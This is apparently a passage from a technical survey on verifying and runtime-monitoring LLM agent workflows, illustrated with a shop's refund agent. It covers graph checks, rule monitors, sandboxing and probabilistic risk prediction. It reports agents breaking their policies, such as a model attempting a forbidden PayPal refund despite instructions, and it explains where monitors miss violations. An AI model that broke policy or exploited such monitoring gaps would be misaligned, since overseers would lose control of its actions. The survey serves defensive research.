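Deleting human nodes works for one norm. For other norms about order, *Agentproof* searches the graph and the norm's automaton together, because a node doesn't show which path the agent took to it. The refund agent can reach "reply" with or without an approval, and some norms depend on which happened.

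The search moves through pairs (*v*, *q*), where *v* is a node and *q* is the automaton's state after it has read *σ*(*v*), the event for *v*. The event is the tool's name for a tool node and the node's kind for any other node. If the graph has an edge from *v* to *u*, the search can move from (*v*, *q*) to (*u*, *δ*(*q*, *σ*(*u*))), where *δ* is the automaton's transition table. There are at most |*V*| · |*Q*| pairs, where *Q* is the set of automaton states. The refund agent has 8 nodes and its automaton has 3 states, so there are at most 24 pairs.

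*Agentproof*'s rule language cannot express "no refund before approval" for this search, but the method works with any finite automaton. The automaton from the previous section therefore serves here, with any visit to "human approval" counted as an approval. The program starts with (start, Waiting) and explores pairs in order of their distance from it. With the extra edge in the graph, the search takes three steps:

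| Step | Pair the program explores | New pairs it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start, Waiting) | (classify, Waiting) |
| 2 | (classify, Waiting) | (router, Waiting) |
| 3 | (router, Waiting) | (look up order, Waiting), (reply, Waiting), (refund, Violated) |

The program stops at (refund, Violated). It recorded which pair led to each new one, so it can trace back and return the path start → classify → router → refund. By then it has found only 6 of the 24 possible pairs.

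Without the extra edge, the search continues until there is nothing new to find:

```
Waiting:   start, classify, router, look up order, reply, exit
Approved:  human approval, refund, reply, exit
Violated:  none
```

The program has followed every edge out of each of these ten pairs, so no path can produce any others. No path, however long, breaks the norm. "Reply" and "exit" appear twice because the agent can reach them with or without an approval.

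The joint search can also find faults that the check for human-free paths misses. Suppose the shop requires a new approval for each refund, and a developer adds an edge from "refund" back to itself so that the agent can retry a failed payment. Every path to "refund" still passes through a human, so the check for human-free paths finds no fault. The developer then runs the joint search with the stricter automaton, in which a refund in Approved leads back to Waiting. The search reaches (human approval, Approved), then (refund, Waiting), then (refund, Violated), and reports a path with two refunds after one approval.

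That report may be a false alarm. If the agent retries only after a payment has failed, no customer gets paid twice, but the graph doesn't record whether a payment succeeded. Xavier and colleagues assume that a run might take any conditional edge, even one whose condition can never be true. This avoids overlooking a path, but they did not measure how many false alarms it causes. A developer who gets too many may start to ignore the reports.

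The proof that the search misses no violation also has a small gap. In the proof, the automaton reads a node's event when the search leaves that node. If "refund" had no outgoing edge, the search would never leave it and so would never register the refund. Developers can avoid this by fixing dead ends first.

### Planted defects and real ones

Xavier and colleagues evaluated *Agentproof* on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves, of 5 to 12 nodes each. Five had structural defects: two had dead ends, one had an unreachable exit, one had a router with direct edges, and one had a tool node with no tools. Ten had no human node. The team deliberately included known bad patterns, so these figures show that the program finds the defects it was designed to find, not how often real workflows have them.

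Not all of the ten missing human nodes are clear defects, either. Xavier and colleagues report a precision of 0.75 for this check with one false positive, which implies only three true positives. The other six must be cases they classed as arguable, since a low-risk workflow may not need a human. The unreachable exit could also be harmless. It was in a brainstorming workflow whose agents take turns indefinitely, and a message limit elsewhere in the code might end the discussion without appearing as an edge in the graph.

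They also ran their 15 temporal policies on all 18 workflows with the joint search. For two common policy types, it found every violation that ten random walks through each graph had found. It also found the email draft without a human review, which the walks had missed. The largest search involved 24 pairs. On an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes, the structural checks took about 105 milliseconds, excluding the joint search. An automaton with three states at most triples the number of places to visit, so the joint search should also be fast, and speed hardly matters for workflows with a dozen nodes.

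Business software provides better evidence of how often people draw faulty workflows. Van der Aalst and colleagues cite a study of more than 2,000 process models, at least 10% of which had errors. The models included 604 reference models from the software company SAP. A simple analysis had found obvious flaws in at least 5.6% of these, and a more precise one found flaws in 20.9%. Agent workflows may have a different error rate, but their developers can make the same mistakes, such as letting a case get stuck halfway.

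Many defects are not visible in the graph's structure. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* compares checks that use only structure with checks that also use information on how each step executes, such as which inputs a step needs before it starts and how the framework merges values that several steps write to the same field. The extra information raised recall, the share of known defects found, from 0.24 to 0.81 for workflows that stall or never stop, and from 0.31 to 0.81 for corrupted shared data. If these results hold more widely, a checker that uses only the graph would miss about three quarters of the workflows that stall or never stop, even though these defects seem like ones a graph should reveal.

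### Building a graph from source code

*Agentproof* extracts the order of steps but not the flow of information between them. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou et al., 2026) builds a more detailed graph from an agent's source code. In its example, a research agent can search the web and hand the task over to a second agent, which can send email after an approval. The two agents share a memory. Ordinary program analysis has trouble with this code because the developer never writes a call from one agent to the other. The developer only lists the second agent as a possible recipient, and the framework carries out the handover.

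*AgentFlow* has rules for 143 such constructs in five frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. It first finds the agents, prompts, models, tools, memories and approval rules in the code, and works out which variables refer to them. It then connects them in three graphs that share the same nodes. The first shows which components belong to which agent, the second which agents and tools can run next, and the third where information can flow. *AgentFlow* can also follow routing that the agent decides during a run, if the code lists the possible destinations.

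Wang and colleagues use these graphs to look for "prompt-to-tool" risks, in which text from a prompt could influence a sensitive action. The program reports a prompt *p*, an agent *a* and a sensitive tool *c* if three conditions hold:

- information can flow from *p* to *a*,
- control can pass from *a* to *c*,
- *a* supplies arguments to *c*.

The refund agent would meet all three conditions if the program treated the customer's message as a prompt and the refund tool as sensitive. The human approval would not change this, because the second condition holds with or without an approval step between the agent and the tool. From such a report, the developer can learn that outside text can influence the refund amount the model writes, but not whether the model will write 400 instead of 40.

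Wang and colleagues ran the program on 5,399 GitHub projects, so their results are a much better source of real-world rates than those from 18 workflows with planted defects. The program reported risks in 238 projects, or 4.4%, and took a median of 14 seconds per project. Two of the researchers read the code behind 100 reports and judged 73 of them correct. In 25 of the other 27, the flow of information was real but the tool could do little harm, for example because it could only read a database or do arithmetic.

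Wang and colleagues also inspected 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report, and found nine risks that the program had missed. The causes included tools that the code attaches while it runs and developers' own wrappers. If far more agents have no report than have one, the program may miss more risks than it finds, so the 4.4% could be too low despite the false alarms. Wang and colleagues describe their graphs as over-approximate, meaning that the graphs include flows that might never occur. This is true for constructs that the program recognises, but the graphs omit flows through code that it doesn't recognise.

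### Assembling workflows from typed blocks

Flandre and colleagues have the developer supply more information upfront so the checker has less to infer. The developer assembles the workflow from reusable blocks, each representing a kind of operation, such as assessing a report, planning a response or enforcing a decision. A workflow is a tuple *W* = (*A*, *S*, *M*, *B*, *E*, *G*) of agent roles, state variables, message types, blocks, execution edges and guards. A guard is a condition for running a block, such as "the account is not banned". The execution edges cannot form a loop, so feedback has to pass through the state variables and takes effect in a later cycle.

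Their program checks twelve rules. One requires a strong action, such as a ban, to pass through a single decision point. Another requires several sources of evidence to be combined before they affect an account, so that one bad post doesn't count twice. A third requires an action against a post's author to use the author's identity, not the identity of the person who reported the post. In the shop, a similar rule could catch a refund step that pays whoever wrote the message instead of whoever placed the order.

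The guards and state variables reveal faults that *Agentproof*'s graph cannot represent. In one case study, on disputes between Wikipedia editors, a ban that removes an editor's permission to write on every page also prevents the editor from writing an appeal. The appeal step still has edges leading to it, but the banned editor cannot use it. One of the twelve rules covers this case.

Flandre and colleagues tested the program on 48 workflows derived from three designs for moderating social media and Wikipedia. Half were correct, and half had one to three planted errors. The program found every error and raised no false alarms. It also found all expected errors in 168 variants that kept the logic but changed the graph, for example by splitting one agent's work between two. The planted errors were violations of the program's own rules, so, as Flandre and colleagues say, the test shows only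 that they implemented the rules correctly. It is not yet known whether the twelve rules cover the mistakes that developers actually make.

### What a pass means

Once the shop removes the extra edge and the graph passes the joint search, every path to a refund in the extracted graph goes through "human approval" first. This includes branches that no test has triggered, and it holds whichever language model the shop uses.

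However, a run can visit the approval node without getting approval. Suppose the developer mixes up the node's two outgoing edges, so that a refusal leads to "refund" and an approval leads to "reply". The graph has the same nodes and edges as before, so it still passes the check, but the agent now pays only the refunds that employees refused. The refund of 400 dollars and the unrequested refund also pass, because both follow the same path as a correct run. Before deployment, a developer can check what happens inside a step only by making assumptions about the model, as *Lean4Agent* does.

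Passing the check also applies only to the graph that the program extracted. In one bug from *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, an agent resumed a run from a saved state that belonged to a graph with a different shape. Checking the new graph would not guarantee anything about the steps that ran before the save.

A pass can be misleading when a single node holds all of the agent's tools, as is common for agents that plan as they go. *Agentproof* treats a visit to a tool node as one event containing the names of all its tools. If the node contained both an approval tool and a refund tool, *approve* and *refund* would become true together at the first visit. That satisfies ¬*refund* W *approve*, so the graph would pass even though the agent could call the refund tool first and never ask for approval. Giving each tool its own node avoids this, but then the developer has to decide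 in advance the order of steps that the model was supposed to choose.

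## Monitoring actions against explicit rules

A 400-dollar refund passes every check of the workflow graph even when only 40 dollars were approved, so a runtime monitor has to catch it. If the monitor receives the refund call before the payment goes out, it can also prevent the loss.

### Three verdicts

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* defines a monitor as a tuple *M* = (*Q*, *q*₀, Σ, *V*, *δ*, *λ*). *Q* is the set of states, *q*₀ the initial state, Σ the set of inputs and *V* the set of verdicts. When an input *σ* arrives in state *q*, the monitor moves to *q*′ = *δ*(*q*, *σ*) and returns the verdict *λ*(*q*′), if that state has one. This is an automaton with outputs, but *Q* can be infinite, so a monitor can also store an amount.

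While the agent is running, the monitor has only the beginning of the trace, which may not determine whether a rule is satisfied or violated. Runtime verification therefore commonly uses three verdicts. A rule is satisfied for good if every possible continuation satisfies it, violated for good if no continuation does, and undecided otherwise. The automaton for "no refund before approval", ¬*refund* W *approve*, has one state for each verdict. Waiting is undecided, Approved is satisfied for good, and Violated is violated for good.

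Small changes to a rule can remove one of the verdicts. If every refund needs its own approval, the rule can never be permanently satisfied, because the agent could always make another refund without asking. The duty to reply, F *reply*, can be permanently satisfied but not permanently violated while the run continues. In a conversation with no fixed end, the rule "every message eventually gets a reply" stays undecided forever, because a late reply may still arrive and a later message may still go unanswered. A monitor for this rule is useful only if the developer adds a deadline.

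A monitor that blocks a call must still be able to accept a corrected one. Suppose the model attempts a 400-dollar refund, the monitor blocks it, and the model then corrects the amount to 40. If the monitor has recorded the blocked attempt as a violation, it stays in a violation state whatever happens next and refuses the correct refund too. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* therefore separates attempts from completed effects. The audit log keeps the attempt, but the monitor uses only completed effects when it checks a new call. Restarting the monitor after every refusal would not work, because that would also erase its record of the approval. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) solves the problem by keeping two traces, one of accepted events and one of all events.

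### What a monitor can enforce

In 2000, Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that can only stop a run can enforce only safety properties. When the monitor stops a run, the events so far become the whole run. Every beginning of an acceptable run must therefore be acceptable by itself, since the monitor has to allow it. Every unacceptable run must also go irreparably wrong after a finite number of events, or there would be no point at which the monitor should stop it. These two conditions define a safety property. The duty to reply fails the first condition because a run that has only looked up an order is the beginning of a good run but contains no reply, so stopping it there would guarantee a violation.

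Most monitors for agents block a single call and return an error. Unlike stopping the run, this lets the model try something else, but it still cannot make the model reply. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later studied edit automata, which are monitors that can also suppress and insert actions. The shop's monitor could then send a standard reply whenever a run is about to end without one. It could also enforce a rule that every refund needs an entry in the accounts, by holding the refund back until the agent has made the entry and then releasing both.

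A monitor can also change an action. The monitor by Kahani and colleagues, which checks rules from the EU's data protection law, can forward, redact or block an event. If a call to look up a customer includes a date of birth that the task does not need, the monitor can remove the date of birth, check the call again and let it through.

These extra powers have risks. A standard reply satisfies the rule but may not answer the customer's question. If the monitor changes a refund from 400 dollars to 40, the amount is correct, but the model may still tell the customer to expect 400 dollars unless the software reports the change to the model. The altered call also needs its own check. The proof of prevention in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* covers only allowing and blocking actions.

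### A rule that catches the 400-dollar refund

In *AgentSpec* (2025), each rule has an enforcement as well as the trigger and condition described earlier. In one example, the trigger is a financial transaction, the condition is that the amount exceeds a threshold, and the enforcement is to ask the user for confirmation. Another kind of enforcement makes the agent re-examine what it has done. A rule for the shop could have the same three parts, here in simplified notation:

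```
rule refund_matches_approval
trigger   refund(order, amount)
check     amount != approved_amount(order)
enforce   block the call and alert an employee
```

When the model writes `refund(1182, 400)`, the function `approved_amount` looks up order 1182 in the shop's records and returns 40. The amounts differ, so the rule blocks the payment. A limit of 500 dollars would have let it through. If no employee has approved a refund, the function must return a value that no refund can equal, or an unapproved refund might pass.

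The developer has to supply the function because the rule doesn't record earlier steps in the run. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) classes AgentSpec among the tools that check each call in isolation. This limitation is tolerable for refunds, since a shop has to store its approvals anyway, but awkward for rules about the order of many steps. The session rules described in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* avoid this problem because they can refer to earlier events.

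AgentSpec was designed for agents that run code, robots that act in the physical world, and self-driving cars. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested it on customer service, which is closer to the shop. They used τ-bench, a benchmark of 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks in which a language model plays the customer and the agent has to follow a written company policy. The table shows results for the open-weight model Qwen3-32B with no guardrail, with AgentSpec, and with the paper's own system, Agent-C. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

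| Guardrail | Retail: policy followed | Retail: task completed | Airline: policy followed | Airline: task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

AgentSpec more than doubled the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policy. Its failures included flight cancellations that the airline's policy did not allow. However, Kamath and colleagues wrote the rules for this comparison, and AgentSpec's developers might have written better ones.

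The average task took 409 seconds with AgentSpec and 333 without a guardrail. Evaluating the rules probably explains very little of the difference. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* reports that one monitor added about 0.3 milliseconds to a tool call and eight together added 0.9, though these monitors did no real analysis. More likely, the model spends the extra time trying again after a refusal and taking steps that it would otherwise have skipped.

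### Checking a call as the model writes it

Agent-C checks each call before it leaves the text generator. Its rules can refer to earlier calls, their outputs and the current state of the tools. The shop's first two norms fit into one rule:

```
before(
  refund(order=o, amount=a), True,
  f: human_approval(order=p, amount=b),
  p == o && a == b && output(f) == "granted"
)
```

An approval for the same order and amount, with the result "granted", must come before any refund. The word `True` means the rule applies to all refunds. As with the weak until, one approval would cover two 40-dollar refunds.

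The check relies on Z3, a constraint solver. Such a program determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. With an open-weight model, Agent-C works as follows:

1. The model writes the tool's name and arguments, and Agent-C checks that each argument has the right type.
2. Agent-C appends the proposed call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into formulas.
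3. Z3 determines whether some continuation of this trace satisfies every rule.
4. If one exists, the tool runs. Otherwise, Agent-C deletes the text back to the tool's name and the model writes a different call, with a penalty on the rejected choice.

The model can therefore draft a refund of 400 dollars, but the draft never reaches the refund tool. In terms of the three verdicts, Agent-C accepts a call unless it would leave the rules permanently violated.

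Partial deletion needs word-by-word probabilities, which commercial providers do not give outsiders, so for their models Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts the model again. Kamath and colleagues compared both methods on the small model Qwen3-8B. The agent followed the policy in every retail task with either method, but it completed 42.1% of the tasks with partial deletion and 36.5% with re-prompting. Re-prompting also increased the discarded text from 18 to 257 tokens (word fragments) per model run.

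Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the rules and Agent-C accepts a call, the trace still complies once that call is added. They assume that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime, so the proof does not cover cases such as an employee withdrawing an approval just before the payment. The language can also express obligations, such as closing a file after opening it. If the model tries to finish with an obligation outstanding, Agent-C ends the run with an error, and the theorem about complete runs covers only runs that end without an error. This fits Schneider's result, since Agent-C can refuse actions but cannot make the model perform them.

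For GPT-5, a model from 2025, the results on τ-bench's ordinary tasks were:

| GPT-5 | Policy followed | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Retail, no guardrail | 91.9% | 71.0% |
| Retail, Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% |
| Airline, no guardrail | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| Airline, Agent-C | 100% | 42.8% |

Overall, Kamath and colleagues report that Agent-C raised the share of tasks in which GPT-5 followed the policy from 83.7% to 100%, and the share it completed from 66.1% to 70.6%. The policy figures match their tables if the average includes 34 extra tasks in which a customer tries to obtain something forbidden. The completion figures do not match the tables, which average 61.0% without Agent-C and 64.3% with it over the 165 ordinary tasks, a gain of 3.3 percentage points instead of 4.5.

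A guardrail can raise completion because a task counts as failed if the agent violates a rule. When Agent-C blocks a forbidden call, the agent gets another chance to do the task properly. The 100% result is not very surprising, since Agent-C refuses every call that breaks the encoded rules. It shows that the program works as designed, but not that the rules capture the company's policy.

The adversarial tasks show why a written instruction is not enough. In one, a customer demands a refund to a PayPal account, although the policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy in its instructions but tried to make the refund anyway. It followed the policy in only 4 of the 17 adversarial retail tasks on its own, and in all 17 with Agent-C. Newer models may well break fewer rules unaided.

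### Commands with hidden effects

A monitor can tell from a refund call what the call will do, but many agents work in a terminal, where a single command can start a script that reads, copies and uploads files. A monitor that receives only the text of the command has little to check. Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records its system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. It infers simpler actions, such as "copy" or "upload", from these calls. If the policy permits the actions, Tether applies the changes to the real file system; otherwise, it discards them. It also holds outgoing network requests until the policy permits them.

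Tether labels each file and passes the label on when data move. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive inventory over it, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second, because the copy changed the report's label from "public" to "sensitive". It would also block the second upload if the agent had first moved the inventory through several temporary files.

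The policy engine is written in Lean 4, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved four properties of how the engine evaluates policies, for any system of labels:

- If a rule denies an action, adding more rules to the policy cannot permit it.
- If one policy requires another, nothing in the first can permit what the second denies.
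- The order in which a developer lists the rules makes no difference.
- A denied action leaves the labels, the agent's privileges and the record of what it has read unchanged.

They also proved seven statements about the 24-rule policy used in their experiments. One is that a model that starts without secret data never receives any. Another is that sensitive data are sent out only to local machines or approved services. The proofs cover sequences of permitted actions of any finite length.

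All of this applies only to the simplified actions, not the system calls. If the program that translates between them misses a copy, a secret file can end up labelled "public", and the engine will permit its upload, as it should for a file with that label. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation program instead of proving it correct. They generated sequences of file operations with known correct translations, carried them out through randomly chosen commands, and compared the results. They also had a language model attack the system. The attacks' success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as they fixed the gaps, including one involving hard links, which give a file a second name.

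On recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks that it could model and interrupted 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Some of the interruptions occurred because the agent searched all files, including secret ones. Sistla and colleagues also tested the Auto Mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, in which a language model reviews each command. With its default rules, Auto Mode caught 91.6% of the attacks and interrupted 9.7% of the harmless runs. When given Tether's policy as text, it caught 89.2% and interrupted 3.5%, so it interrupted fewer harmless runs than Tether but missed more attacks.

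These figures probably overstate Tether's performance. Sistla and colleagues refined the policy by running it on traces from the benchmarks, so the results do not show how it would do on unfamiliar tasks. They also excluded runs with background processes or databases, which Tether can block but not follow in detail. They estimate that 28.2% of the runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other need someone or something to judge content. For example, a rule about the movement of data would not stop an agent from adding malicious code to a file it is allowed to edit.

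Tether also follows one run at a time, so it cannot check norms that require comparing runs, such as "the refund must not depend on the customer's surname". Any single refund may look reasonable even if the surname affected it.

### Several kinds of evidence for one rule

Some norms combine conditions that no single method checks well. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) splits each clause of a policy into a spatial part, a temporal part and a part about the content of text. In its main example, an agent plans medical evacuations for an army. A flight under the protective medical marking may carry only medical material. The agent requests the marking, plans a route across the front line, changes the cargo list and sends the aircraft across. The structured field on the list still reads "cargo",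 but the free text mentions ammunition.

Each step is acceptable by itself. A system can refuse the crossing only if it combines the earlier grant of the marking, the aircraft's position and the wording of the list. A milder version could occur at the shop if an employee clicks "approve" but writes in the comment field that the customer should get store credit. The order of events and the amount are correct, and only the comment shows that the refund is wrong.

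Kekatos and colleagues tested the parts separately and together in simulations of medical evacuation, military supply and a civilian setting. With all three parts, they observed no successful attacks and no false alarms. Each part alone, and each pair, let a substantial share of attacks through. This is good evidence that the parts are not redundant, but little evidence of how often real violations need all three, because the framework was designed for such combinations. In a separate experiment, a planner that did not know the policy reached a forbidden state in most missions without the checks and in none with them. About four in five runs with a refusal still ended in a permitted outcome.

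Their software also has to treat all the facts that one call makes true as simultaneous. For example, a single call may both open a channel and move a record. A monitor that counts time in events would advance its clock twice if it received these two facts one after another, and its time limits would gradually drift.

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* reports a similar experiment with two monitors for its incident-response agent. A temporal monitor checks for a recent approval and a recent backup before a repair, and blocks reports that its input labels as secret. A second monitor reads each outgoing report and checks its destination and text. The agent follows seven scripted paths with 6 unsafe and 28 safe requests:

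| Active monitors | Unsafe requests carried out | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Temporal only | 2 | 0 |
| Report only | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The temporal monitor missed a report to an unapproved address and a secret report that carried the wrong label. The report monitor missed two repairs, one without approval and one with an approval that was too old.

Each monitor receives only some of the trace, partly to keep secrets from spreading. Let obs(*τ*) be what the monitor receives of a trace *τ*, and *b*(*τ*) the correct answer for that trace. The monitor can always be right only if any two traces that look the same to it have the same correct answer, that is, if obs(*τ*) = obs(*τ*′) implies *b*(*τ*) = *b*(*τ*′). Suppose an employee approves a refund for order 1182 and the agent pays one for order 1183. If the monitor receives no order numbers, this trace looks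 the same as a correct one, and no improvement to the rule will let the monitor tell them apart. In the paper's version of this test, removing the incident numbers let an agent use the approval for one incident to send a report about another.

When the evidence is ordinary language, another program has to turn it into something a rule can check, and that program makes mistakes. The monitor by Kahani and colleagues labels each event with the kinds of personal data it contains and the purpose they serve. Its rules are exact. For instance, a marketing email needs an earlier consent to marketing, which only the shop's consent system can record, so a customer's claim to have agreed yesterday has no effect. With perfect labels, no attack in their tests succeeded. When they corrupted 10% of the labels in each category but kept the same rules, up to 12% of attacks succeeded and up to 16% of harmless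 cases raised false alarms.

### When monitors disagree

If the temporal monitor permits a refund and the amount monitor rejects it, the software needs a policy for combining the verdicts. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* translates each monitor's vocabulary into four common verdicts: permit, reject, inconclusive and error. It then combines them in one of three ways. Under "deny-overrides", one rejection blocks the call. A unanimous policy requires the monitors to agree, and a priority policy gives some monitors more weight than others.

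Deny-overrides blocks the 400-dollar refund because the amount monitor rejects it. If the developer gives priority to the temporal monitor, the refund goes through because an approval came before it. Priority makes sense when two monitors check the same thing and one is more reliable. These two check different things, so passing the temporal check doesn't show that the amount is allowed.

Deny-overrides blocks more harmless calls as monitors are added. If three monitors each wrongly reject 5% of harmless calls, and their mistakes are independent, together they block about 14%. Kekatos and colleagues reduce this risk by using four verdict values that separate definite verdicts from presumptive ones, so a component that can only estimate what a text means cannot issue a definite refusal. Someone must still decide how to handle a presumptive refusal, and the precautionary policy in their main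 results blocks the action.

The developer also has to choose whether a call goes through ("failing open") or is blocked ("failing closed") when a monitor crashes or takes too long. Failing closed is the obvious choice for the refund tool, since a late refund does less harm than a wrong one. It is a poor choice for the reply tool, where a broken monitor would leave every customer without an answer.

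## Monitoring against models learned from past runs

The monitors described so far compare each call with a written norm. A monitor can also compare a run with a model built from earlier runs, to check whether an action is unusual or risky rather than whether it is forbidden. An action is unusual if it rarely or never occurred in the earlier runs, and risky if a violation often followed it.

A 900-dollar refund may be unusual for a shop that mostly sells books, but it breaks no norm if an employee approved that amount. Drafting a refund is permitted and common, but risky if the model often gets the amount wrong. If the agent has been paying unrequested refunds for late parcels for months, each one breaks a norm even though it is not unusual.

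### Estimating the chance of a violation

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first published as *Pro2Guard* (2025), describes a monitor for risky situations. The monitor is meant to warn several steps before a rule in a system like AgentSpec would react.

The developer first collects runs of the agent and reduces every step to a symbolic state, which records only whether a few conditions taken from the norm are true. If the norm is that a household robot must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on, the conditions are "stove on", "robot in kitchen" and "time limit passed".

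A program then counts how often each state follows each other state. These counts are used to build a Markov chain, a model in which each transition has a fixed probability that depends only on the current state. If *n*ᵢ is the number of visits to state *i* and *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of moves from *i* to state *j*, the simplest estimate of that transition's probability is *n*ᵢⱼ / *n*ᵢ. ProbGuard normally uses (*n*ᵢⱼ + 1) / (*n*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ), where *k*ᵢ is the number of states that can follow *i*. This smoothing gives a small probability to transitions that are possible but have not yet occurred.

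Suppose the shop's records produce this chain (the numbers are invented):

| Current state | Working | Refund drafted | Finished | Norm violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Refund drafted | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Let *r* be the probability that a run ends in a violation. It is 1 once a norm is violated and 0 once the agent has finished. At any other state, it is the average of the risks at the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities:

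```
r(refund drafted) = 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25
r(working)        = 0.1 × r(working) + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0
0.9 × r(working)  = 0.05
r(working)        ≈ 0.056
```

If the shop sets a risk limit of 0.1, the monitor intervenes only when the agent has drafted a refund. ProbGuard expresses the limit as a minimum probability *θ* of staying safe, so a risk limit of 0.1 corresponds to *θ* = 0.9. A higher *θ* is stricter.

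Three out of four interventions at "refund drafted" would interrupt a run that was going to end well. The monitor assigns the same risk to a draft for 40 dollars and a draft for 400, because the state doesn't include the amount. A rule that compares the draft with the approval would stop only the draft whose amount is wrong. Risk estimates are therefore more useful when harm builds up over several permitted steps, as when the robot turns on the stove, leaves to fetch something and doesn't come back.

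ProbGuard can respond by ending the run or by adding a warning to the model's prompt. The warning names the rule, the current state and the predicted transition to an unsafe state. It is only text, so the model can still go ahead.

### What the statistical guarantee covers

ProbGuard's guarantee is of a type called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). If *p* is the true probability that a run stays safe and *p̂* is the estimate from the learned chain, then with enough training runs

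```
Pr(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ
```

The outer probability refers to the random choice of training runs. With *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05, at least 95% of possible training sets would give an estimate within 10 percentage points of the truth. The guarantee limits the error of the estimate, not the number of violations. An error of 10 points is large for the shop, because a true risk of 0.15 at "working" is consistent with the estimate of 0.056 but above the shop's limit of 0.1. A smaller *ε* tightens the guarantee, but the number of training runs needed grows roughly with 1/*ε*².

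Even with *ε* = 0.1, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that household tasks need 530 to about 100,000 runs. Driving would need far more, because a car stays in the same symbolic state for long stretches, so very rare transitions have a large effect on the result. For driving, they therefore drop the smoothing and accept a weaker guarantee, which covers only the property being checked and needs 185 to 1,016 runs. Their experiments used 30 runs per scenario, so the guarantee does not apply to the published results.

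The guarantee also assumes that the symbolic states contain everything relevant. Suppose refunds go wrong mostly when the customer has already complained twice, but the state "refund drafted" doesn't record complaints. More training runs would then make the estimate of average risk more precise, but wouldn't separate the dangerous drafts from the others.

The guarantee also does not cover errors in the conditions themselves, such as a detector that overlooks personal data. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) use the rates of such errors to calculate an upper limit on the probability of a violation, without assuming that the errors are independent. For example, if two detectors each miss 5% of personal data and their errors are independent, both miss the same item in 0.25% of cases. If they tend to fail on the same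 items, the figure can be as high as 5%, and a safe upper limit has to allow for that.

### Warnings on the road and in the kitchen

The driving tests used Apollo, a driving system that runs on other neural networks and hand-written logic, with no language model. ProbGuard gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. In separate runs without violations, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues measured how often it raised a false alarm:

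| Minimum probability of staying safe (*θ*) | Warning time, shortest to longest | False alarms in safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a setting where the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe run, so it is not impressive. In the more informative results at *θ* = 0.3, four of the seven warnings came at least six seconds ahead and the other three less than a second ahead. One of those three came only 0.01 seconds ahead, less than the roughly 0.1 seconds the monitor needs for a check.

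The household tests are closer to the subject, since a language model, GPT-4o-mini, controlled a simulated robot:

| Response to a predicted violation | *θ* | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn the model | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| End the run | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| End the run | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| End the run | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
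| End the run | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |

Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, but task completion also fell, from 59.38% to 47.74%. The paper reports task completion as 80.4%, which is the share of the original rate that remained. Ending the run at *θ* = 0.9 reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the robot completed only about one task in ten.

At a similar completion rate, warning the model worked better than ending the run. With *θ* = 0.3, ending the run allowed slightly more completed tasks but about twice as many unsafe runs. However, the comparison does not include simply reminding the model of the rule at every step, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the predictions.

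### Learning while the agent runs

ProbGuard's chain stays fixed after deployment. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes updating the model during operation. AgentGuard records each step as a state, an action and the resulting state, and builds a Markov decision process from the observed frequencies. Unlike a Markov chain, a Markov decision process separates what the agent chooses from what happens next. For example, the agent chooses to run a test, and the test passes, fails or times out with certain probabilities.

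After each update, a program called Storm calculates quantities that the developer has specified. For Koohestani's example of an agent that repairs software, Storm can calculate the chance that the agent fixes the bug, the expected number of further cycles, or the chance that it never writes a fix. If a value crosses a limit, AgentGuard can alert a person or trigger an automatic response, such as stopping an agent that seems to be stuck in a loop.

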